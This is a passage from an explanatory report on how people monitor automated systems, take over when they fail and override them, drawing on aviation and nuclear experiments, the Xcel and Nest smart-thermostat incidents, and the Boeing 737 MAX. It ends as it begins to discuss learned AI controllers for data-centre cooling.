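*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the thermostat example.

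When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently. This suggests they really were monitoring poorly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. The paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain the participants' poor performance overall.

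That conclusion depends on the costs in the model, and weighting a missed malfunction differently might change it. Still, the simple claim that people were rationally ignoring a good system doesn't fit the 1993 experiment very well. People with consistently poor automation had the most reason to check it, yet they detected fewer failures than people whose automation was poor only half the time. People may have been adjusting their attention in a sensible direction but using a misleading cue, since they responded more to whether the automation's behaviour changed than to how often it failed.

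### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to give the task back to people from time to time. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), participants did the tracking and fuel tasks over three 30-minute sessions while an automated system monitored the engine. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did. The task stayed automated for everyone else.

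All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that could receive the task back detected significantly more failures than before. Giving the task back only to people who needed it also worked, which matters because every period of manual control gives up some of the benefit of automation. The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it doesn't show how often they would need another period of manual control over months or years.

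Another remedy is to expose people during training to automation failures, which are rare in ordinary practice. In laboratory tests, people who have seen an aid fail tend to check it more thoroughly, but they may still follow its advice when it is wrong.

People don't always stop using automation after they see it fail. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. The proportion of students who used it did not fall after it failed, and in a later experiment a third of the pilots kept using it the whole time it was failing. Yet only 35% of the students used the automation under normal conditions, and 50% when they were busy. Overreliance and underuse can therefore occur in the same experiment.

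Instructions may help people monitor automation, but the evidence is mixed. They perhaps helped the students at the radar screen, who knew that the aid would fail and had to stay alert for only two hours. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent automation bias, which suggests that a warning in a manual will not achieve much.

Changing the equipment may be more dependable. Parasuraman and Riley, who call over-reliance on automation "misuse", list workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its indicators are among the influences on monitoring. After their driving experiment, de Waard and colleagues recommended that the system show its status clearly and make its failures obvious. They also thought that drivers should not have a passive role if designers expect them to take over.

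### Which of these conditions exist at home

A householder has far more competing tasks than a participant in a flight simulation, including cooking, work and childcare, and nobody has told them to act as a backup for the thermostat. The first part of the definition of complacency, a responsibility to monitor, is therefore mostly missing at home. It seems harsh to call someone complacent for not checking a thermostat they bought so that they wouldn't have to think about it.

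The laboratory results still help predict which errors a household will miss. In a false away, when the thermostat wrongly treats the home as empty, the cold alerts anyone who is awake. Flight simulations have no comparable cue, so the experiments probably overstate how often people at home would miss this error.

A thermostat's failure to detect that the residents have left is much more like the engine failures in the simulator, because nothing draws their attention to it. The thermostat also seems consistent to them, since the house is warm whenever they are home. These conditions make it easy to stop checking, as some of the Nest owners had.

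The experiments can't show how quickly this happens at home, because they lasted minutes or hours and used tasks that people had just learned. The household calculation suggests that checking briefly every week or two might be enough if hidden faults were costly, and that checking less often would be enough if they were not. But owners can't easily work out the right interval, because they don't know how often the thermostat fails and can only find out by checking it.

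A thermostat could send a message when the heating has run for several hours while every phone was away from home. This would alert the owners to wasted energy, as discomfort alerts them to a cold house. It could also lead to automation bias. If someone left a phone at home, the thermostat wouldn't send the message, and the owners might take the lack of a message to mean that the heating was off.

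## How well people take over when automation fails

Someone who notices that an automated controller has failed must then do its job. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to leave people badly prepared for this. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants, where operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits.

Designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators still have to handle the rest, usually including abnormal conditions that nobody planned for. Automation therefore takes away the easier work that gave operators practice for handling these conditions.

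### Losing the skill that a takeover needs

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moving a process to a new level by hand makes a few well-judged adjustments and the process settles quickly, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. The ability to judge the size and timing of an adjustment fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a novice when taking over. If the process then starts to swing back and forth, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are responsible. The fault probably also calls for unusual actions, which take more skill than normal running.

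Knowledge fades too, because people recall facts less easily when they seldom use them. Bainbridge also thought that people come to understand how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no such preparation and must act on whatever they can immediately see.

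Losing manual skill and losing situation awareness are separate problems, although researchers often treat them together. Manzey and colleagues, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call the combination "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity". Situation awareness means knowing the state of a system, what that state means and what will happen next. It can lapse within minutes, but a person who has time to look around may recover it. Manual skill fades over months or years, and being alert on the day doesn't bring it back. Practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill, and better displays or an earlier warning may help with lost awareness.

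Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge points out that a controller may compensate for the fault so well that nobody notices it until the controller can no longer compensate. Suppose a house's heat pump is slowly failing. The thermostat runs the electric backup heater more and more, so the rooms stay at 68°F. The residents may discover the fault only on the coldest night of the winter, when the backup heater can't keep the house warm by itself.

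Turning a thermostat's dial takes little skill, and a house changes temperature slowly enough to give people time to think. But a family that has left the schedule to a learning thermostat for three winters may no longer know how long the house takes to warm up, or how far to lower the temperature when they are asleep or out. They could still turn up the heat on a cold evening, but they would find it harder to run the heating economically by hand.

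Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it odd to train operators to follow written instructions and then rely on them to handle whatever the instructions left out. Ironically, she added, the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

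For some failures she did not want to rely on people at all. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the equipment should shut itself down. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea beyond automation. They define an irony as a solution that makes a problem worse, and apply the idea to their own field's reliance on training, procedures and design. For instance, a new procedure meant to help with takeovers could give operators one more thing to remember during an emergency.

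*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and on experience in industry. It contains no experiment comparing operators who have kept in practice with operators who have not. Most later experiments can't show how much skill operators lose without practice, because their participants learned the task shortly before the automation took it over and had little skill and no time to lose it. These experiments mainly test the loss of awareness.

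### Slower decisions after a failure

Endsley and Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying stored rules. The conditions ranged from no help to full automation. In between, the system made recommendations, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person vetoed its choice. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

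People who had worked with more automation generally had less situation awareness, and those with less awareness tended to make decisions more slowly after the automation failed. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely occurred because people shifted from active to passive processing, taking in less when they watched a system make decisions than when they made the decisions themselves.

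That explanation differs from complacency, because a passive observer might check all the displays and still understand less of what they show. If so, reminding people to check more often would solve only part of the problem.

The drawback Endsley and Kiris measured was a delay in taking over, and how much that matters depends on the equipment. A few extra seconds make no difference to someone whose house is getting cold, but they could matter a great deal to a driver whose car has stopped keeping its distance from the vehicle in front.

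According to a 2021 presentation to the US National Academies, loss of awareness can also keep people from noticing a failure if they have stopped watching the process. Others notice the failure but don't understand what the automation was doing, so they intervene wrongly or too late. An override can therefore come too late even if the controls work.

Keeping the final decision seems to help people stay ready. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots did a simulated task three ways: by hand, with partial automation and with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. But this result concerns attentiveness while the automation was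 working, and responding quickly to a signal is much simpler than taking over a failed system.

Other results don't fit the pattern. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared many ways of dividing a dynamic control task between a person and a computer. Situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, and performance after a failure had almost no consistent relationship with the amount of automation. This may be because people with less to do have more time to look around, as long as no other task takes up that time.

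### What 18 experiments found together

Single experiments disagree like this, so it helps to combine them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis that combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

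The experiments used such different tasks and measures that the researchers compared only the order of the results. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people performed. They counted two systems as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. A rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is +1 if performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 if it got worse with every step, and about 0 if performance did not consistently improve or worsen.

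Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. The correlation is +0.82, whether the best system saved two seconds or two minutes. In an experiment with only two systems, any significant difference gives +1 or −1.

The meta-analysis averaged these correlations across the experiments that had measured each outcome.

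| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The clearest result is that more automation improves routine performance. This is unsurprising, since designers rarely build automation that makes ordinary work worse. But in one of the 16 experiments, routine performance fell as automation increased.

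The takeover figure covers cases where the automation worked reliably for a while and then broke down completely, and people had to do the task by hand. People did worse after more automation in five of the nine experiments and better in one. The other three found little or no relationship. The average effect was significantly below zero (p = 0.031), but the test was one-sided, meaning it checked only for an effect in the predicted direction. In the same kind of test, the result for awareness was barely significant (p = 0.049) and the result for workload was not significant.

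Another weakness of the awareness result is that the researchers combined direct measures, such as questions about what people knew, with indirect signs, such as following wrong advice from the automation. Someone who accepts bad advice may well have lost track of the situation, but accepting it is also a failure of performance. Counting it as low awareness could make awareness and performance look more closely connected than they are.

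The researchers then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Experience, the number of simultaneous tasks and the type of display made no clear difference, although with so few experiments the researchers could easily have missed one. Competing tasks did matter a lot in the complacency experiments, so perhaps they affect whether people notice a failure more than how well they deal with it afterwards.

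One difference stood out, between automation that only gathers and analyses information and automation that also chooses or carries out an action. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with takeover performance fell to −0.90. The researchers suggested that choosing an action makes people think about the situation in a way that helps them later. They advised designers who are seriously worried about takeover to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

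If they are right, a thermostat that detects an empty house and suggests a setback should leave its owner better prepared than one that makes the change itself. The −0.90 has been influential, but it appears to be an average of only two experiments. Only two of the six have a takeover result in the meta-analysis's table. Those results, −0.816 and −1, average −0.91, and both come from the same three researchers. The other seven takeover results average about −0.17.

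Another problem for the proposed explanation is that the experiment with the −1 found no relationship between automation and situation awareness. People did worse after the failure without any measured loss of awareness. The boundary may still be real, and the results of Endsley and Kiris point the same way. But the researchers found the boundary by searching the data afterwards, and two related experiments are weak evidence for a design rule.

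The meta-analysis also concluded that no middle level of automation gives people its benefits without making them any worse at taking over. The correlations can't show how much worse takeover gets at each step, because they would look the same whether it got slightly worse with every increase in automation or much worse with the last one.

### Expert crews in a nuclear control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the results might therefore hold only for simple tasks that people can learn in a few hours. They saw little sign of the trade-off in the experiments with professionals or military personnel.

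In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) describe an experiment they ran with eight licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each crew used four versions of a computerised system that guided them through operating procedures, ranging from manual to highly automated.

In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The operators were supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a disturbance in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown forced the crews to deal with the stuck valve again while handling other problems.

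More automation did not significantly affect how fast or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness scores rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that operators using the more automated versions felt they cooperated less well with the system and had more out-of-the-loop difficulties.

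The same presentation covers three other studies. In an earlier test of automated procedures, people did routine work more efficiently with automation and handled failures no worse. However, most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone rather than in crews. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators had to help when something failed. The researchers found 17 moments in the recordings when the crews had probably lost track of the plant. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the loss of performance they had expected had not occurred. They also tried to calculate how automated each of the six scenarios in a 1998 study had been, but different calculations could support almost any answer.

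Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 experiment:

- A valve in the plant had failed, while the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness measure asked operators, after the scenario, how important various readings had been. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, and the paper gave them too little weight.
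- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference in performance.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection can be illustrated with a household example. A broken furnace and a thermostat that wrongly treats the house as empty can both leave a house cold, but only the second is an automation error. An automated aid that keeps working might well help people deal with the broken furnace. But in the simulator, the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure, so the crews lost at least some of its help. Equipment faults that prevent automation from doing its job are common enough in practice to be worth testing, even if the experiment tests a slightly different prediction.

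In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. To answer the complaint about sample size, they added comparable data from two more scenarios. The larger analysis had a reported statistical power of 94%, or a high chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They also thought it unfair to criticize their measure of awareness when the meta-analysis had accepted so many indirect measures.

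The new analysis addresses the objection about sample size fairly well. The objection to the awareness measure is harder to dismiss, because judging afterwards which readings mattered is different from knowing the plant's state at the time. So the finding that automation improved awareness is weaker than the finding that it didn't noticeably harm the crews' response. The operators' ratings may have been an early sign of problems that the scenarios were too short to reveal, or they may just have reflected dislike of an unfamiliar system.

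Wickens and colleagues describe the effect in complex workplaces as an open question. The evidence from experts is thin on both sides, and unlike most people who take over from automation, these crews had licences, written procedures and colleagues, and knew that the experimenters were watching them. A later nuclear study by Hall and colleagues (2023) only partly confirmed its predictions about computer-based procedures. It found some benefits from procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls, which is consistent with the case for automating the information and leaving the action to the operator.

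Households don't closely resemble either group. Residents have no training in running a heating system, but they know their own comfort better than a student knows a simulated power plant. After an ordinary false away, they only have to turn a dial, and months of automation probably wouldn't make people much worse at that. The laboratory results are more relevant when the resident has to work out why the heating is off or build a new schedule.

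### When routine savings outweigh a rare failure

Even a real trade-off doesn't settle whether to automate, because the routine benefit might be worth more than the occasional bad failure. A hypothetical example with explicit costs makes the comparison easier. Suppose a household or business makes 1,000 routine decisions. When people make them by hand, their errors cost $20 in total. Automation cuts the cost of routine errors to $5, but once in the 1,000 decisions it has a larger failure. That failure costs nothing if someone catches it and L dollars if nobody does. If m is the probability that people miss it, the expected cost of automation is

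5 + m × L,

and automation is cheaper than working by hand as long as L is less than 15 / m.

People in the 1993 flight simulation missed 67% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 18% when it varied. At a 67% miss rate, automation is no longer worthwhile once an uncaught failure costs more than about $22, whereas at 18% the limit is about $83.

| Cost of the larger failure if uncaught | By hand | Automated, 67% missed | Automated, 18% missed |
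|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $11.70 | $6.80 |
| $50 | $20 | $38.50 | $14.00 |
| $100 | $20 | $72.00 | $23.00 |

People's attentiveness affects whether automation is the better choice only when a failure costs somewhere between $10 and $100. At $10, automation is better even if people are inattentive, and at $100 it is worse even if they catch most failures.

Assuming that a caught failure costs nothing is optimistic, given what Bainbridge and the takeover experiments suggest. If people who notice the failure take over so slowly or clumsily that they prevent only half the damage, the limit for the attentive group falls from $83 to about $25, and the limit for the inattentive group from $22 to about $18. Most of the advantage of noticing a failure then disappears, so money spent on alerts may be wasted unless people also know how to respond.

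Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which people become less aware, and less likely to be able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more capable and reliable. Improving automation can still be worthwhile, depending on the numbers. If the larger failure happened once in 10,000 decisions instead of once in 1,000, the limit would rise to 150 / m. Even if nobody ever caught a failure, automation would break even with failures costing $150, a higher limit than the less reliable system reached with attentive people.

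The calculation also assumes that people working by hand never have a failure as large as the automation's. They sometimes do, so automation compares better than the calculation suggests. On the other hand, the calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $100, and a household that couldn't afford to lose $10,000 would reasonably prefer to lose the $100.

Very expensive failures need a different approach. If the heating stays off during a hard freeze while the residents are away, burst pipes might cost $5,000. At one such failure in 1,000 decisions, the $15 routine saving would justify automation only if people missed fewer than 0.3% of the failures. The more attentive group in the flight simulation missed 18%, and these residents aren't home. A separate low-temperature alarm would help only if someone could get to the house in time. A simple backup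 thermostat that turns on the heating below 45°F, whatever the main one is doing, would protect the pipes without anyone taking over, if the furnace still works.

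## When people try to override and cannot

Participants in the takeover experiments had working controls, even if some used them slowly or badly. In an override failure, a person tries to intervene and the attempt doesn't work.

Paying more attention helps little when overrides often fail. Suppose residents notice 80% of a thermostat's serious errors and try to override each one, but the override works only half the time. They then correct 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the errors. If they noticed every error, they would still correct only 50%. If they still noticed 80% but the override worked 95% of the time, they would correct 76%.

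An override can fail for several reasons:

- Someone else, such as an electricity company, has locked the setpoint.
- The thermostat has lost power or crashed, so its dial does nothing.
- The command has to travel through an internet service that is down or no longer exists.
- The thermostat accepts the command and later reverses it, as happened to the Nest owner whose thermostat came out of Away mode while he was still away.
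- The command works, but too late to prevent the harm.

Only a lock defeats the override on purpose.

### The Colorado lockout of 2022

On August 30, 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Xcel confirmed that these customers belonged to AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that lets the company adjust their cooling when demand is high. They received $100 for joining and $25 a year.

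With temperatures outside in the 90s, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and saw a message about an "energy emergency". He had overridden similar messages before, but this time the setpoint stayed at 78 or 79°F.

Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. Nobody appears to have verified those readings, but a house can get hotter than a 79°F setpoint. In the terms it filed with a regulator in 2019 for the programme's Minnesota customers, Xcel Energy says it can reduce demand by raising the setpoint or by switching the air conditioner off and on, for instance every 15 minutes. If a house needs its air conditioner 70% of the time to stay at 79°F, running it half the time will let the house get warmer. An air conditioner too small for the weather could have the same effect.

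Customers could normally opt out of an adjustment at any time, but WPXI reported an exception for rare system emergencies. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override their thermostats. He blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use.

Xcel defended the lock by saying that customers had chosen to join and that some brief discomfort made the electricity supply more reliable for everyone. But Talarico had not known that the thermostat could be locked. The exception had never applied before, so people who had overridden every earlier adjustment had good reason to think they always could.

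Some customers said they had never agreed to take part. In a follow-up story a week later, Denver7 quoted a man who said he had never joined AC Rewards or received its payments, yet had found his thermostat locked. Xcel maintained that customers join its programmes voluntarily.

The follow-up also describes a woman in Greeley who paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner was broken. The technician found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, another Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on. She later suspected that Saver's Switch was the cause. If so, she had noticed the problem and acted on it, but could not see who was controlling the equipment.

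### Why a utility might refuse overrides

In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked Xcel Energy whether every customer could opt out at once. Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that the regional grid operator could require mandatory events, which customers could not opt out of. The Minnesota terms allow mandatory events only under a formal grid alert, issued when a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected needs.

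A simple calculation shows what the utility gains from a lock. Suppose it needs to cut demand by 20,000 kilowatts, and each home that takes part saves one kilowatt. If a share q of the homes override the adjustment, the utility needs

20,000 / (1 − q)

homes in the programme. With no overrides it needs 20,000. If 10% override, it needs about 22,200, and if 40% do, about 33,300.

A utility could therefore allow overrides and enrol more homes to make up for them, if it could predict how many people would override. The override rate on ordinary days may be a poor predictor of the rate in a grid emergency. The ecobee users in Ontario overrode price-based adjustments on only about 5% of summer days, but an emergency is likely to come on the hottest days, when many people want more cooling at once.

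The alternative may also be worse for the customers themselves. When Colorado's grid came under strain again in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) warned of possible rotating power cuts lasting up to an hour. A power cut stops the refrigerator as well as the air conditioner. Many households would prefer several hours at 79°F, though it isn't clear that Colorado would have had power cuts in 2022 without the lock.

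That argument is weaker for a household with a baby or someone who is ill, but a lock without exceptions still applies to them. In the example, letting the 2% of homes with the greatest medical need override the adjustment would require only about 400 more homes. A small exemption like this seems worth the extra homes.

Even when customers are free to override, Xcel's Minnesota terms allow it to change the conditions for those who opt out often or remove them from the programme. The terms also forbid tampering with the thermostat, and for the first two years Xcel owns any thermostat it installs free of charge. A customer who replaced a locked thermostat with a simple one might regain control of the temperature but break the agreement.

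### After 2022

Romine agreed in 2022 that the company should look for ways to improve its communication with customers. It is unclear whether Xcel has since changed the emergency exception in its Colorado terms. In August 2026, the payments listed on Greater Grid, the site where customers enrol, were still $100 and $25. Xcel also told customers on the site that they could "opt out of any event, any time" and did not mention emergencies.

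Google gave Nest owners a similar assurance in 2024. It said that Xcel might call a "critical" event at any hour, but that users could stop taking part at any time by changing the temperature. Neither page gave readers any reason to expect that their thermostats could be locked.

Customers may still be locked out of their thermostat controls. KPRC AM 950's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026) reports that Kyri Baker, a customer in Colorado, wanted to set her thermostat to 75°F so that her daughter could fall asleep, but could not set it below 79°F. The station links the incident to Saver's Switch, while KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) attributes it to AC Rewards. AC Rewards is more plausible because it works through the thermostat, while Saver's Switch uses a separate device on the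 air conditioner.

The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) describes a video that seems to be about the same incident. The woman says opting out should be easier for households with infants or elderly people, which suggests there was some way to opt out, even if turning the thermostat down didn't work. The outlet could not verify her account, so the evidence is weaker than for the 2022 lockout, which Xcel itself confirmed.

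Utilities may need these programmes more in future. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, reports that Xcel expects a shortage of generating capacity and plans to cover part of it with such programmes.

Other utilities promise that customers can always override, as the City of Austin does for its own thermostat programme. But the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that some thermostat users had been unable to opt out despite such assurances from energy companies. One Texan said he couldn't lower the temperature on his Nest even after the peak period had ended at 5:30 p.m. His video doesn't establish the cause, but a thermostat that stays locked until it receives a release message could stay locked too long if the message never arrived.

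### The Nest battery fault of 2016

In January 2016, some Nest thermostats stopped working during cold weather. A December software update contained a bug that drained their batteries, and its effects appeared about two weeks later. The journalist Nick Bilton, whose account appears in NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, had set his thermostat to 70°F for the night. A crying baby woke him and his wife at 4 a.m. The baby's room was at 64°F, and the Nest was off.

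Once awake, the Biltons knew that the house was cold and why, but they couldn't use the dial because it was part of the thermostat, which had lost power. The phone app didn't help either. Owners had to charge the thermostat with a USB cable and press a button on it, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline*.

The full procedure for restarting a Nest thermostat could take nine steps, including taking it off the wall, charging it for 15 minutes, putting it back, pressing a series of buttons and charging it again for at least an hour. Nest offered to send an electrician to customers who couldn't manage this. One owner found out while travelling that the thermostat was offline and called the company, but got no solution and could not reach the device to restart it.

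Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers but did not say how many had lost their heating. The fault affected only second-generation thermostats, according to Higginbotham's *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (2016).

A thermostat's dial and phone app both depend on the thermostat working, so together they protect users less than two independent systems would. Suppose the thermostat and the app each have a 1% chance of failing in a given winter. If either could run the heating without the other, the chance of both failing in the same winter would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Because the app works through the thermostat, the chance of having no control is at least one in 100.

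Another San Francisco owner had a similar problem with his Nest the previous November. After more than an hour on hold with the company, he bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25, which let him run the heating without Nest's software or support line.

### Commands that the thermostat reversed

Higginbotham's Nest thermostat had a different fault in December 2015. It was set to 68°F but sometimes raised the temperature to 76°F in the middle of the night. Nest blamed a connection to her garage-door opener, which was supposed to tell the thermostat when she left home. The opener's manufacturer confirmed that the opener could not set the temperature. She disconnected it anyway, and the heat went up again a few nights later.

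Nest then blamed a connection to her fitness tracker. The problem stopped after she disconnected that too, although this doesn't prove the tracker caused it. Charlie Wood, whose company made another app that worked with the Nest, had the same fault on some of his own thermostats. Nest told one of his customers that his app was responsible, but the app could only read the temperature.

Higginbotham's dial worked, and she could turn the heat down whenever she woke up, but she couldn't make the change last. Because several services were connected to the thermostat, neither she nor the company could easily tell what had changed the setpoint. A record of each change and its source would have helped more than a better dial.

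Some reversals are normal, such as when a programmable thermostat returns to its schedule after a temporary change. A reversal is an override failure when it comes sooner than the resident had reason to expect.

### Losing the network or the manufacturer's support

A thermostat can also keep running while its owner loses a way to control it. In October 2025, Google ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat. Owners could still change the temperature and schedule on the device, but they could no longer control it from their phones, so they could not override it while away from home.

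Some equipment has less local control. When Amazon's cloud service had a major outage that same month, some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers could not adjust the temperature through the app. Eight Sleep then added a Bluetooth connection so that a phone beside the bed could control the cover without the internet. Although a mattress cover is not a heating system, the example shows that people can lose control of a device right next to them if its commands have to travel through a distant server.

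### Overrides that come too late

An override can prevent harm only if the user has enough time to notice the problem, reach the controls, get them working and wait for the equipment to take effect before the harm occurs.

If Bilton had started the repair at 4 a.m., the two charging periods alone would have lasted until 5:15. The slow heat pump in the 2010 study by Lu and colleagues, which warmed a house by one degree every 15 minutes, would then have taken another hour and a half to warm his house from 64 back to 70°F. In practice the house would not have been warm until some time after 6:45, because it would have kept cooling during the repair.

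For an empty house in a hard freeze, the crucial question is when the owners find out. A house without heating cools in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the temperature outside. If it loses about 2.5% of the remaining difference each hour, its temperature after t hours is approximately

outdoor temperature + (starting difference × e^(−t/40)).

If the house starts at 68°F and it is 10°F outside, the house reaches freezing after about 39 hours. The table shows how many of those hours are left when an alarm goes off at different temperatures.

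| Alarm temperature | Hours after the heating fails | Hours left before the house reaches 32°F |
|---|---|---|
| 60°F | 6 | 33 |
| 45°F | 20 | 19 |

A family 24 hours from home could get back before the rooms reached freezing if the alarm went off at 60°F, but not if it went off at 45°F. They actually have less time than this, because pipes in outside walls can freeze while the rooms are still above freezing. Asking a neighbour with a key to override the thermostat might work better than using an app.

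### What pilots could still switch off on the Boeing 737 MAX

The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved a more serious version of the same problem. An automatic function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by adjusting the trim, the angle of the horizontal tail. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers, not learned ones, and in both crashes it acted on false readings from one sensor.

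On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column. Indonesia's accident investigators explained in their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that pulling back did not stop MCAS, because Boeing had designed it to work while the pilot was doing so. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Two cutout switches on the central console still disconnected the trim motor.

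The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019 used those cutout switches, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report. This stopped MCAS from moving the tail, but it also disconnected the motor that gave the pilots their easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done. They had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, and could not. The flight data then show electric trim commands, so the motor had power again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

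### Tests of a usable override

These cases suggest five requirements for a usable override. A resident can check most of them before anything goes wrong.

| Requirement | How to check it on a home thermostat |
|---|---|
| Independent power and path | Turn off the internet router and see whether the dial still works. Find out what could run the heating if the thermostat were dead. |
| Visible state | See whether the display shows the current setpoint, what set it and whether anyone has locked it. |
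| Lasting effect | Change the temperature, then check it an hour later and again the next morning. |
| Enough time | Time how long the house takes to warm by a few degrees, and compare the longest likely absence with how fast the house would cool. |
| Safe default | Find out what the heating does when the thermostat loses its power, its sensor or its connection. |

Manual overrides vary in how independent they are of the system they override. A dial that works without the internet protects against a cloud outage but not a flat battery. A separate mechanical thermostat protects against both, though neither helps if the furnace is broken. It makes sense to guard first against the failures that would do the most harm.

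If Xcel did switch off the Greeley woman's air conditioner, showing her that it had done so would have saved her a repair bill. Showing the system's state also helps people choose the right response. They can call the utility about a lock, connect a USB cable if the battery is dead, or disconnect the service if the connection is faulty. Under its Minnesota terms, Xcel announces mandatory events by e-mail, which someone standing at the thermostat may not have read.

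The right default depends on which danger it needs to prevent. If a thermostat loses power and the furnace stays off, the pipes can freeze. If the furnace stays on, the rooms could become dangerously hot. A separate backup thermostat set to 45°F avoids both problems.

A utility can't let everyone override an emergency adjustment and also count on the full reduction in demand. It could still make a lock safer by having the thermostat end it after a fixed number of hours, without waiting for a message, and release it early if the room reached, say, 84°F. If some Colorado homes did reach 88°F, the temperature rule would have given their residents control again while leaving most of the 22,000 thermostats locked.

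## What happens when people supervise learned AI systems

Data centres and large buildings use learned controllers to keep temperatures within limits while using little energy, much as a home thermostat does. The main difference is that trained staff monitor the equipment and can switch the AI off without having to do its work themselves.

### Cooling data centres and large buildings

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began with a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Human operators then applied those settings. Google reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut cooling energy by up to 40%, a figure that Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the industry's best-known benchmark.

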